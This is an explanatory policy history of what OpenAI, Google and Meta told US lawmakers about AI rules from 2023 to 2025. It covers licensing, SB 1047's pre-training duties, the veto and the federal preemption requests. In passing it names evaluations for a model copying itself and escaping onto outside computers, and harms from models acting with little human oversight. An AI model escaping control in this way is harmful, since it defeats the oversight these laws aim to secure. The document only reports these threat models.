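# OpenAI, Google and Meta on AI rules before training, rules before release, and federal control (2023–2026)

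## Duties before training, duties before release, and the licence Altman proposed in 2023

OpenAI, Google and Meta are American companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, all three have told US lawmakers which rules on those models they would support and which they would oppose. Their statements address when in a model's life a rule should apply, which government should make it, and whether it should be binding.

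The companies differ in which model weights they release. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Altman (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that nobody outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft received the weights of its most powerful models. Google withheld the weights of its Gemini models but released those of the lighter Gemma family, according to its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024). Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model, and Meta (2024) reported that US government departments were building tools on it.

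A rule can start to apply before training, before a company's own staff use the model, before release, or after release. A pre-training obligation is a legal duty that applies before a training run begins. The training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. A deployment-focused rule starts to apply when a company releases a model or someone puts it to a particular use.

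| Form | What the developer must do | Can it apply before the model exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Hold the government's permission, which the government can withdraw | Yes |
| Registration or notification | Tell the government about a model or training run | Yes |
| Safety plan | Write down how it will prevent serious harm, and follow the plan | Yes |
| Test | Measure what the model can do | Only on earlier or half-trained models |

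California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that all three companies opposed, would have required a safety plan before training began. States can pass such laws unless Congress preempts, or overrides, them. A federal law that preempts state rules may replace them with strict rules, weak rules, or none.

Any of these duties needs a threshold, which could be based on compute or on capabilities. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and a developer can calculate it from the equipment and the schedule before training starts. For example, if 100,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and spend 40% of that capacity on useful work, together they do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The developer can't calculate a model's capabilities this way. It can guess at them from earlier models, but it needs a model to test before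 it can measure them.

### What Altman told the Senate

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In his written statement, he said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". The "or" matters because a company that only has to register can go ahead even if the government objects. In his spoken opening, he asked for licensing and testing instead, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

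While questioning Altman in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham noted that a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a power plant. Altman agreed that AI tools should require a licence too, and that an agency should be able to revoke it even if this put the company out of business.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency with the power to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licence. Second, he proposed safety standards built on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he wanted independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, to audit whether a model met the standards. The licence could apply before training, since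 an "effort" can start well before there is a model. Altman described the tests as ones a model has to pass "before it can be deployed into the world".

Senator Jon Ossoff then asked how the law would define what it covered. Altman replied that the easiest threshold to set was an amount of compute, though lawmakers would have to keep adjusting it, and in particular lower it as developers found more efficient algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same ability with half the operations, the 29-day run calculated above takes about two weeks and uses 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

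Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he called harder to do but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate a person's beliefs or behaviour, and one that can help create novel biological agents. Both capabilities are identified after a model has been trained.

Altman also meant the licence for future AI systems. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology, and pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman accepted this and said licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work), "not for what these models are capable of today". He did not know how far off that was. On this account, OpenAI would not have needed a licence for anything it was selling when he spoke.

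His most direct remark about timing came in an exchange with Senator Josh Hawley over an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought a pause by the calendar was the wrong idea. What mattered was "audits, red teaming safety standards that a model needs to pass before training". (Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its failures.)

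Taken literally, this makes no sense, since nobody can audit or attack a model that does not exist. Altman may have misspoken, as he went straight on to the standards OpenAI had used in deciding to deploy GPT-4. Or he may have meant that the newest model must pass before work starts on its successor. His next remarks fit that second reading rather better. When Hawley pressed him, he separated training from deployment and said OpenAI saw nothing that should stop it from training another model. He acknowledged that this could change, and that a company might one day fear creating something dangerous "even in that process, let alone the deployment". This is the basic argument for a pre-training obligation, but he did not propose one.

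Altman proposed that the federal government issue the licences, and he also wanted international standards. He did not ask Congress to override state law. Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, brought up differing state rules because he worried that companies might have to train a separate model for each jurisdiction.

### Was it a pre-training obligation?

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), dated 12 June, four weeks after Altman's Senate hearing, is the best evidence that the company wanted rules before training. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. OpenAI's reply went further than anything Altman had told the senators. It proposed that the government consider registration for "training processes that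 are expected to produce highly capable foundation models" (foundation models are general-purpose models that others build on). It suggested that developers might need a "license to create" models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. It also raised the possibility of licensing the firms that supply computing power, to help enforce these requirements.

An agency could run these proposals as a single system. A developer would register a planned training run and apply for permission, and a licensed data-centre operator could turn away anyone without it. OpenAI also called its unusual need for computing resources "a promising basis" for placing extra duties on companies like itself, which gives the agency a threshold it can apply before training.

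Ten days later, Altman sent the Senate written answers to follow-up questions. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and compared them with the licences common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Much of the wording in the answers matches the comment to the Commerce Department, but they omit the registration of training processes, the "license to create" and the licensing of computing providers. The duties he named were risk assessments before deployment, and security and deployment safeguards. He left open how to define the models the law would cover.

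The version that reached Congress contained less about training than the other one. Calling this a retreat would be too strong, because the senators had asked broad questions and received a condensed answer that still included licensing.

Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of the tests a model must pass before deployment. Altman replied by describing OpenAI's own practices. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than their predecessors, often because OpenAI had used far more compute to train them. Some checks had numerical targets, such as the share of requests in a risky category that the model refused. For others, the company judged whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a stable point. An agency could not have taken a set of pass marks from this answer, and the whole procedure dealt with the decision to deploy. OpenAI also used compute to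 pick out models for closer review, although Altman had told Ossoff that compute was the less accurate measure.

*Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman published on 22 May 2023 with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set out a more ambitious scheme for a more distant technology. By superintelligence they meant systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence. They expected that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power over any effort above a threshold of capability "or resources like compute". The body could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also raised the idea of a collective agreement to cap annual growth in frontier capability.

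A cap of that kind would have to apply to training, because a company breaks it by training a model past the limit. The post suggested that tracking compute and energy use could make the plan workable, and that companies might begin carrying it out voluntarily before individual countries did. It is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought the most powerful systems would one day require, but weak evidence of what they wanted Congress to enact in 2023.

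The licence was in form a pre-training obligation, since a company would need permission to develop a model before training it. The June comment leaves little doubt that OpenAI understood it that way. A table of company positions in *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, also lists OpenAI as a supporter of independent review before training, based on a nine-hour search of public statements.

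OpenAI did not set out what a licence applicant would have to show before a training run could start, and nearly every concrete test, audit and assessment it described came later, before release. Altman's preference for a capability threshold made this gap worse. An agency using one could wait until there was a model to measure, by which time the training it was supposed to authorise would be over, or it could rely on a forecast, as "likely to prove more capable" implies. A compute threshold would let the agency know from the start who needed a licence, though it would sometimes cover the wrong models. Altman named both thresholds and left Congress to choose.

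Others at the hearing proposed rules that would apply at different points. Marcus wanted a safety review before any system reached roughly 100 million people, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hawley suggested letting people sue the companies after they had been harmed.

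### Google and Meta in 2023

*A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023), by Google's president of global affairs, introduced a policy paper that the company published on 19 May, three days after the hearing. In June, Google answered the same Commerce Department consultation and disagreed with OpenAI about who should regulate AI. In a passage reproduced by Competition Policy International, Google backed a "hub-and-spoke approach" "rather than a 'Department of AI'". The hub would be a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, and the spokes would be the regulators that already oversee particular industries.

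Kent Walker argued that AI would touch many sectors and that "we need regulators who understand the unique nuances in each of those areas". The filing gave financial services and health care as examples, according to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). This makes sense, because a bank regulator already knows what a bad lending decision looks like, while a new AI agency would have to learn.

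Google's proposal for which agencies should regulate AI also affects when they could act. A bank regulator becomes responsible for a model when a bank starts to use it. During training, the model belongs to no sector, so no spoke oversees it. NIST, the hub, could not easily fill the gap because it had no power to enforce rules and would have needed Congress to grant it, as the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* pointed out. Google's plan therefore heavily favoured rules on deployment. Wei and colleagues recorded support from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, for reviews before training, but these were internal.

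Meta's conduct that year raised a problem that neither plan addressed. In a June 2023 letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office, senators questioned the "open dissemination" of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2. They saw serious potential for misuse but acknowledged that wide access lets more people find and fix a model's flaws. In July, Meta joined OpenAI, Google and others in making voluntary commitments to the White House. Wei and colleagues list red teaming before release, better security and watermarks on AI-generated audio and images among those commitments, but no review before training. Meta's position on licensing can't be inferred from its release of a model or its voluntary commitments.

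Open weights limit what revoking a licence can achieve. If OpenAI lost its licence, it could switch off a model that runs on computers it controls. Meta could stop distributing Llama, but it could not delete copies that others had already downloaded. An agency therefore has to act before an open-weight model is released, and a check before training would give it more time.

### Who would a licence protect?

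Many people suspected that a licence would benefit the company asking for it. Marcus warned the senators of regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but change little, and cost so much to follow that only big developers can afford them. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. Free-market groups also disliked the principle of licensing. In *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, the R Street Institute complained that requiring costly certification before sale treats new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent".

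Altman had raised the danger himself, just before Marcus did, when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said it could slow American industry until China overtook it, or impose a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle and a smaller one could not. The pressure, he said, "should be on us. It should be on Google", and on the few others in the lead. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects would fall below the threshold, but he said they would still have to follow some rules because a smaller model can do great harm too. In its blog post six days later, OpenAI was more lenient towards them, opposing "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for anything below a significant capability threshold.

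The reply answers part of the objection. A university laboratory or a company building on someone else's model would never have to deal with the licensing agency. Altman also expected that only a handful of firms would train frontier models, regardless of the law, because of the resources required. Applying for a licence might cost little compared with training such a model.

Altman's proposed exemption for small-scale work does less for a challenger that means to catch up. That firm would reach the threshold just as it started to compete with OpenAI and Google, and would then have to satisfy an agency whose standards had developed around its rivals' models. Altman exempted work because it was small, not because it was open source, so an open model as capable as OpenAI's best would have needed the same licence.

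The compute threshold would also have been hard to maintain. As chips get cheaper, more small firms can afford a training run of any given size, so the threshold would have to rise to keep exempting them. But it would also have to fall to keep catching dangerous models, because better algorithms produce the same abilities with fewer operations. An agency would have to decide repeatedly which mattered more, while the largest developers held most of the relevant expertise. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies "will run circles around" a new agency that lacked its own money and scientific staff.

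## The 2024 letters against California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Unlike the proposals from Altman's Senate hearing, SB 1047 was a draft law, with definitions, deadlines and penalties. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote to legislators to oppose it.

### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices when training started, so it would know in advance whether the law applied. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would count as the developer of the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

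The cost test would have exempted more training runs as chips got cheaper. The 29-day run from the earlier example takes about 69 million chip-hours. It would have been covered at $2 per chip-hour, when it would cost about $139 million, but exempt at $1, when training an identical model would cost about $69 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

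| Stage | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|
| Before training begins | Secure the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut it down; write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol; put senior staff in charge of it |
| Before release, or any use beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm; keep test records that outsiders could replicate; take reasonable care to add safeguards; hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remains |
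| Afterwards | Review the safeguards every year; hire an independent auditor every year from 2026; send the state attorney general a signed compliance statement every year; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

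Before training, a developer would have had to publish its protocol with sensitive passages removed and send the same copy to the attorney general. It would not have needed official approval for the protocol or the training run, so the requirement was much weaker than the licence Altman had proposed to Congress. But the bill resembled another of OpenAI's 2023 ideas, licensing computing providers. It would have required data-centre operators to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model and ask whether they meant to train one.

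The attorney general could sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For the $139 million run above, that is about $14 million, then $42 million. But these fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or an imminent threat, a developer that started training without a protocol risked only a court order to comply.

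### From a safety determination to a safety plan

The bill's earlier March version set a more demanding test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury.

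The March version of the bill did not require developers to prove a model safe before training it. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it had security measures, a way to shut the model down and a safety protocol in place. However, it had to hold off training while there was an unreasonable risk that the model's hazardous capabilities would cause critical harm. After training, it would test the model and could try again to make the determination.

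In a letter of 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the determination on behalf of an industry coalition, singling out the requirement to make it "before initiating training" (CalChamber, 2024). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, published the letter. It is good evidence that the industry disliked this pre-training obligation, but weaker evidence of what Google or Meta thought, because coalitions often take positions that some members would not have chosen.

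Amendments in the summer removed the determination from the bill. By June it was called the "limited duty exemption", because a developer that could make it was exempt from many of the other duties. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, a committee analysis from that month, lists "eliminating the limited duty exemption" among its proposed amendments. The final text banned using or releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk, but no longer banned training one.

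In August, Wiener amended the bill again to remove the criminal penalty for perjury and a planned state office called the Frontier Model Division, and to limit fines to cases of harm or imminent threat. Developers still had to have their security, shutdown capability and protocol ready before training began.

### Meta and Google

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener the first letter, five pages long, in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Sherman said there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use.

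This objection has little to do with timing. If nobody agrees on how to test a model for weapons risks, a test run the day before release is as doubtful as one designed before training. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar point in an August letter published by the committee's Democrats. She wrote that the bill relied on NIST guidance that did not yet exist. The problem was worse in the March version, which required developers to implement such guidance, while the final text required them only to consider it.

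Sherman also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The bill covered modified copies of a model as well as the original. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse dangerous requests, but Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that the company probably can't stop someone from downloading a model and fine-tuning it to remove the refusals. The only way to comply might have been to keep the weights private. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the law should work that way, and that any model the bill stopped Meta from releasing should not be released.

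According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024), Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of being blamed for everything others did with them. The bill's final text was narrower, excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere and harm that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies of Llama on other people's computers.

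Meta still had a problem, because a court might have decided that reasonable care meant not releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable model. A law that applied only at release would have created the same problem for Meta's open models unless it also relaxed the rules on modified copies.

Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing" and did not cover start-ups. The $100 million threshold supports his claim about start-ups that train their own models, but those that build on Llama would still have lost out if Meta had stopped releasing it.

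In a letter to lawmakers that The Markup quoted on 12 August, Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". This objection is to California acting alone, and it would apply to a strict rule at any stage of a model's development or use. The warning doesn't show whether Google would have accepted a federal rule that applied before training.

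The warning also depends on companies being able to escape the law by leaving. The bill's duties applied to whoever trained a covered model, and its supporters said that anyone doing business in California would have to comply, wherever they were based. On that reading, Google would still have been covered if it had moved its laboratories to Texas, unless it also gave up its Californian customers. A company could more plausibly have delayed a product in California, which Lofgren also feared.

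### OpenAI's letter and the federal alternative

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the final round of amendments. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of making sure that companies develop and deploy frontier models safely. It objected to state regulation, arguing that rules on frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level".

Kwon's two main reasons were national security and competitiveness. He wrote that the bill dealt with weapons of mass destruction, and that the expertise on those lay with federal bodies such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies. If states competed for the few qualified people, he argued, every agency would be weaker. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies and could drive engineers out of California.

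Kwon mentioned the safety and security protocol only as an example of a national security matter that state officials would be enforcing. He did not call it unworkable, say that the duties before training came too early, or complain about liability. On open models, he said only that the federal government should settle the trade-offs, such as export controls, involved in balancing open and closed releases.

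He left states a role in other areas, including hiring bias, deepfakes and building data centres and power plants. Hiring bias and deepfakes are harms from particular uses of AI, so under this division states would have made rules about how AI is used, while Washington would have made all the rules about the models themselves.

Kwon praised President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, although it contained a duty that applied before training. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies to report planned and ongoing training of the most powerful models, how they protected the training from theft, who held the weights, and the results of red teaming. Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president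 powers over industry for national defence.

The reporting duty required notification, not a licence. Kwon's praise for the order is weak evidence that OpenAI favoured even that, because he wrote that the company had "signed on to" the order and called its contents "a series of voluntary commitments". Those commitments were made three months before the order. The reporting duty was mandatory and applied whether or not a company had signed anything.

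Executive orders are also easy to undo. Wiener had cited this as a reason for California to act, since the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and five months after Kwon had cited it as evidence of federal progress.

Wiener replied at once that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" and acknowledges that the bill is implementable, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The first claim is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the provisions but not to what the provisions required of developers. The second goes too far, because Kwon supported the intent behind "some of its provisions" without discussing whether OpenAI could carry them out.

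Wiener also disagreed that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. He had told start-up founders in July that he had no confidence Washington would act, and that California had passed its privacy law in 2018 after years of similar federal inaction.

### Can a developer show that an untrained model is safe?

The best argument against a pre-training obligation is that nobody can establish the safety of a model that does not exist yet, and it was a strong objection to the March version. New abilities can appear in a model much larger than any before it, so a developer can't reasonably rule out a hazardous one before training. The developer would have had to guess, under penalty of perjury.

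The objection is much weaker against the final text. Without having a model to test, a company can secure its computers, build a way to stop a training run, name the people responsible and write a plan. Anthropic, another developer of frontier models, told California officials that the bill's protocols looked "broadly similar in spirit" to frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntarily. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks.

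Developers would still have had to do some forecasting. The protocol had to name a testing procedure before the developer knew what the model could do, and describe protections that would be good enough if they worked. A developer might choose the wrong tests, but the bill allowed for this by requiring a yearly review and letting the developer change the protocol, provided it published the new version within 30 days.

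Some duties also make sense before training begins, because thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist, including halfway through training, and security added at release would come too late. The case for writing the whole test plan in advance is weaker. The main advantage of doing so is that the company decides what would count as dangerous before it has spent $100 million on a model it wants to sell.

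### Does national security belong to Washington?

Kwon's national security argument is persuasive where the relevant knowledge is secret. A state attorney general can check whether a company followed its own protocol, but not whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate, because the information needed to judge it is classified. A federal agency could test the advice. One federal law would also spare developers from having to meet different definitions in different states.

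But this is an argument for a federal law, and none existed. The bill would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body, and would have yielded to any federal law that preempted it.

Kwon endorsed three federal bills as examples of legislation "to regulate frontier AI models", but none required developers to get a licence or write a safety plan. By his description, the Future of AI Innovation Act would give Congress's backing to the AI Safety Institute, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research computing, and the NSF AI Education Act would train workers.

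The coalition that had opposed the determination in March still opposed the bill after the determination was removed. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators in late August, called the bill "fundamentally flawed" beyond repair and recommended a national approach, pointing to the voluntary commitments many members had made to the White House. The coalition's continued opposition, and its earlier request for federal action in March, suggest that the timing of the duties was never its main concern.

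### Did OpenAI reverse itself?

On 22 August, the day after Kwon's letter, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said Altman had repeatedly called for regulation: "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Both said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely.

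They argued that SB 1047 mostly required what OpenAI had already promised, and added a way to enforce those promises. To show why promises were not enough, they said the company had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures. Kokotajlo told the news outlet CalMatters, as The Markup reported, that Microsoft had made this early deployment to a few thousand users in 2022. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented it or led an employee to report it promptly. If his account is right, it is a good argument for binding rules, though the failure happened at deployment and offers little evidence about duties before training.

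Digital Trends reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the letter a "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and repeated Kwon's case for federal policies. Saunders and Kokotajlo had anticipated that argument. They wrote that Congress had said it was not willing to pass meaningful AI regulation, and that any law it did pass could override California's.

OpenAI had not changed its mind about which government should regulate frontier models. Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023 and had never proposed that states regulate them. Opposing a state law was consistent with wanting a strict federal one.

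In 2023, OpenAI had suggested requiring a federal licence even to create the most capable models. In August 2024, Kwon called for federal rules without naming any duty they should impose on developers. He didn't reject the licence, so "reversal" is a little strong. But OpenAI was now opposing a bill much milder than its earlier proposal, and the alternatives it supported would not have bound it.

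### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. The final Senate vote was 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them.

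This reasoning, which underlies deployment-focused rules, suits some risks better than others. A model is more dangerous when it helps a hospital choose treatments than when it writes advertisements, and a regulator can tell these cases apart only by looking at the use. But a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot, which nobody would call a high-risk environment. SB 1047 was mainly about harms like this one.

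Newsom's point about small models is fair, because compute is only a rough guide to danger. But it is a better argument for a capability threshold, or for a law that covers more models, than for waiting to see where a model is used. Newsom did not oppose safety plans, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom gave OpenAI the veto it wanted in 2024, but he rejected its main argument, that frontier models were a matter for Washington alone. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, a successor law.

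Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom's veto message contradicted itself by faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he made that complaint and said the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Biden's executive order still required them to report their largest training runs, but it did not let the government stop any of them.

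## The 2025 requests for light federal rules that override state law

In February 2025, soon after revoking Biden's executive order, the Trump administration asked the public what it should put in an AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Google and Meta all replied in March and complained about state AI laws. OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override some of those laws, but neither named a binding duty that federal law should place on developers instead.

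### Three submissions to the White House

OpenAI (2025) proposed a partnership with the Commerce Department that companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would offer testing at secure federal sites and coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models, but no model would have to pass a test before release. OpenAI also proposed no duties before training. Its main argument about training was that copyright law should keep letting companies train models on published work. It wanted both open and closed models, and thought any export controls on weights should allow American models to spread abroad.

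In its response (2025), Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws that affect frontier models. It wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for major risks and to keep the ability to test models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also proposed "home government" testing, in which other countries would accept an American assessment instead of running their own. Google took no position on whether governments should restrict open-weight models.

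Google came closest to rejecting pre-training obligations outright, writing that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". The sentence comes from a passage about foreign regulation, so it is weaker evidence of what Google would have told Congress. Google also argued that technical standards often work better than thresholds written into law, because they keep pace with the technology. This is an argument against a fixed compute threshold like the one in SB 1047.

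Most of Meta's submission argued for open models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta warned that export controls on these models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on. An export control on open weights is in effect a rule on release, because people abroad can download a model once its weights are public. Meta also complained that differing state rules raise costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*.

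| Question | OpenAI | Google | Meta, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Preempt rules on frontier model security for companies that join the partnership | Preempt laws that affect frontier models | Objected to fragmented rules |
| Testing before release | Voluntary | Voluntary, with results accepted abroad | No position reported |
| Developer liability | Protection from state rules for companies that join | No liability for customers' misuse | No position reported |
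| Open models | Have both open and closed | No position | Do not restrict |
| Duty before training | None proposed | Opposed "checkpoints" on development | No position reported |

Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be liable for it. This makes sense for many uses. For example, a hospital that installs a chatbot knows how its staff rely on it, while the developer may never find out.

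But Google also wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer gave the example of someone using a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen. Google's own principle is inconsistent with its position in that case. Although someone else commits the crime, the developer takes the steps that matter most when it decides what to train the model on, which requests to make it refuse and whether to release it.

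### OpenAI's bargain

OpenAI said its proposal extended a tradition in which the government learns from companies and gets access to their technology, and the companies get relief from regulation. A company would volunteer to work with a Commerce Department body, perhaps a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute. That body would share classified intelligence about threats, protect any information the company handed over and give the company an easier route to government contracts.

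The company would also gain "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, so in practice the protection would have applied to later bills like it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

It is unclear how much state law OpenAI wanted to override. It introduced the bargain as relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills before state legislatures that year, which covered many subjects, but the protection it then described covered only frontier model security. A law on biased hiring software, for example, would fall under the first description but not the second. Insurance Journal (2025) described the bargain in the broader terms, as relief from state rules in return for voluntary access to models.

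The 2025 proposal differs from the 2023 licence mainly in what happens when a company refuses. A company without the licence could not have gone ahead, whereas one that rejected the 2025 federal terms could still release its model and would remain subject to state law. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if federal testers found that a participating company's model could help someone build a weapon. The proposal would have given the government no new power to stop the model's release.

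The government would still benefit from the chance to test models against classified knowledge. In the same submission, OpenAI wrote that developers should follow clear technical standards and be held accountable when they don't. A voluntary partnership could supply the standards, but OpenAI proposed no way to enforce them.

The offer also benefits a company more when state laws are more burdensome, because the company opens its models to federal testers in exchange for protection from those laws. If Congress overrode state law for everyone, companies would get that protection without giving anything in return.

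### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about winning the AI race against China. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

Only part of his explanation was about approval. He said the best models need computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules restricting any of these would send customers to competitors elsewhere. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, addressed approval more directly, warning against pre-approval requirements "including at state levels".

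Cruz had made it easy to agree with him by describing a "heavy-handed" process that few witnesses would defend. He compared SB 1047 to a state motor vehicle office for registering AI models, although the final bill required no official approval. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval. But the licence Altman had asked for in 2023 was a form of prior approval, and at the hearing he did not defend even a lighter version of it. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations*, called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years before, which is fair on government approval.

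In the introduction to the transcript, Lima-Strong describes Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release, which goes further than Altman's exchange with Cruz. A law could require companies to test their own models without giving an agency a veto, but Cruz did not ask about a law like that.

When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later explained that he was nervous about standards coming too early, but was happy for a government body to adopt ones the industry had already worked out.

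When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he had learned more about how the world works. This was the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his mind. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk, but he did not name any duty that he wanted Congress to impose.

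### The ten-year moratorium

Two weeks later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The bill would have blocked state rules at every stage, from training to use, and contained no federal rules to replace them.

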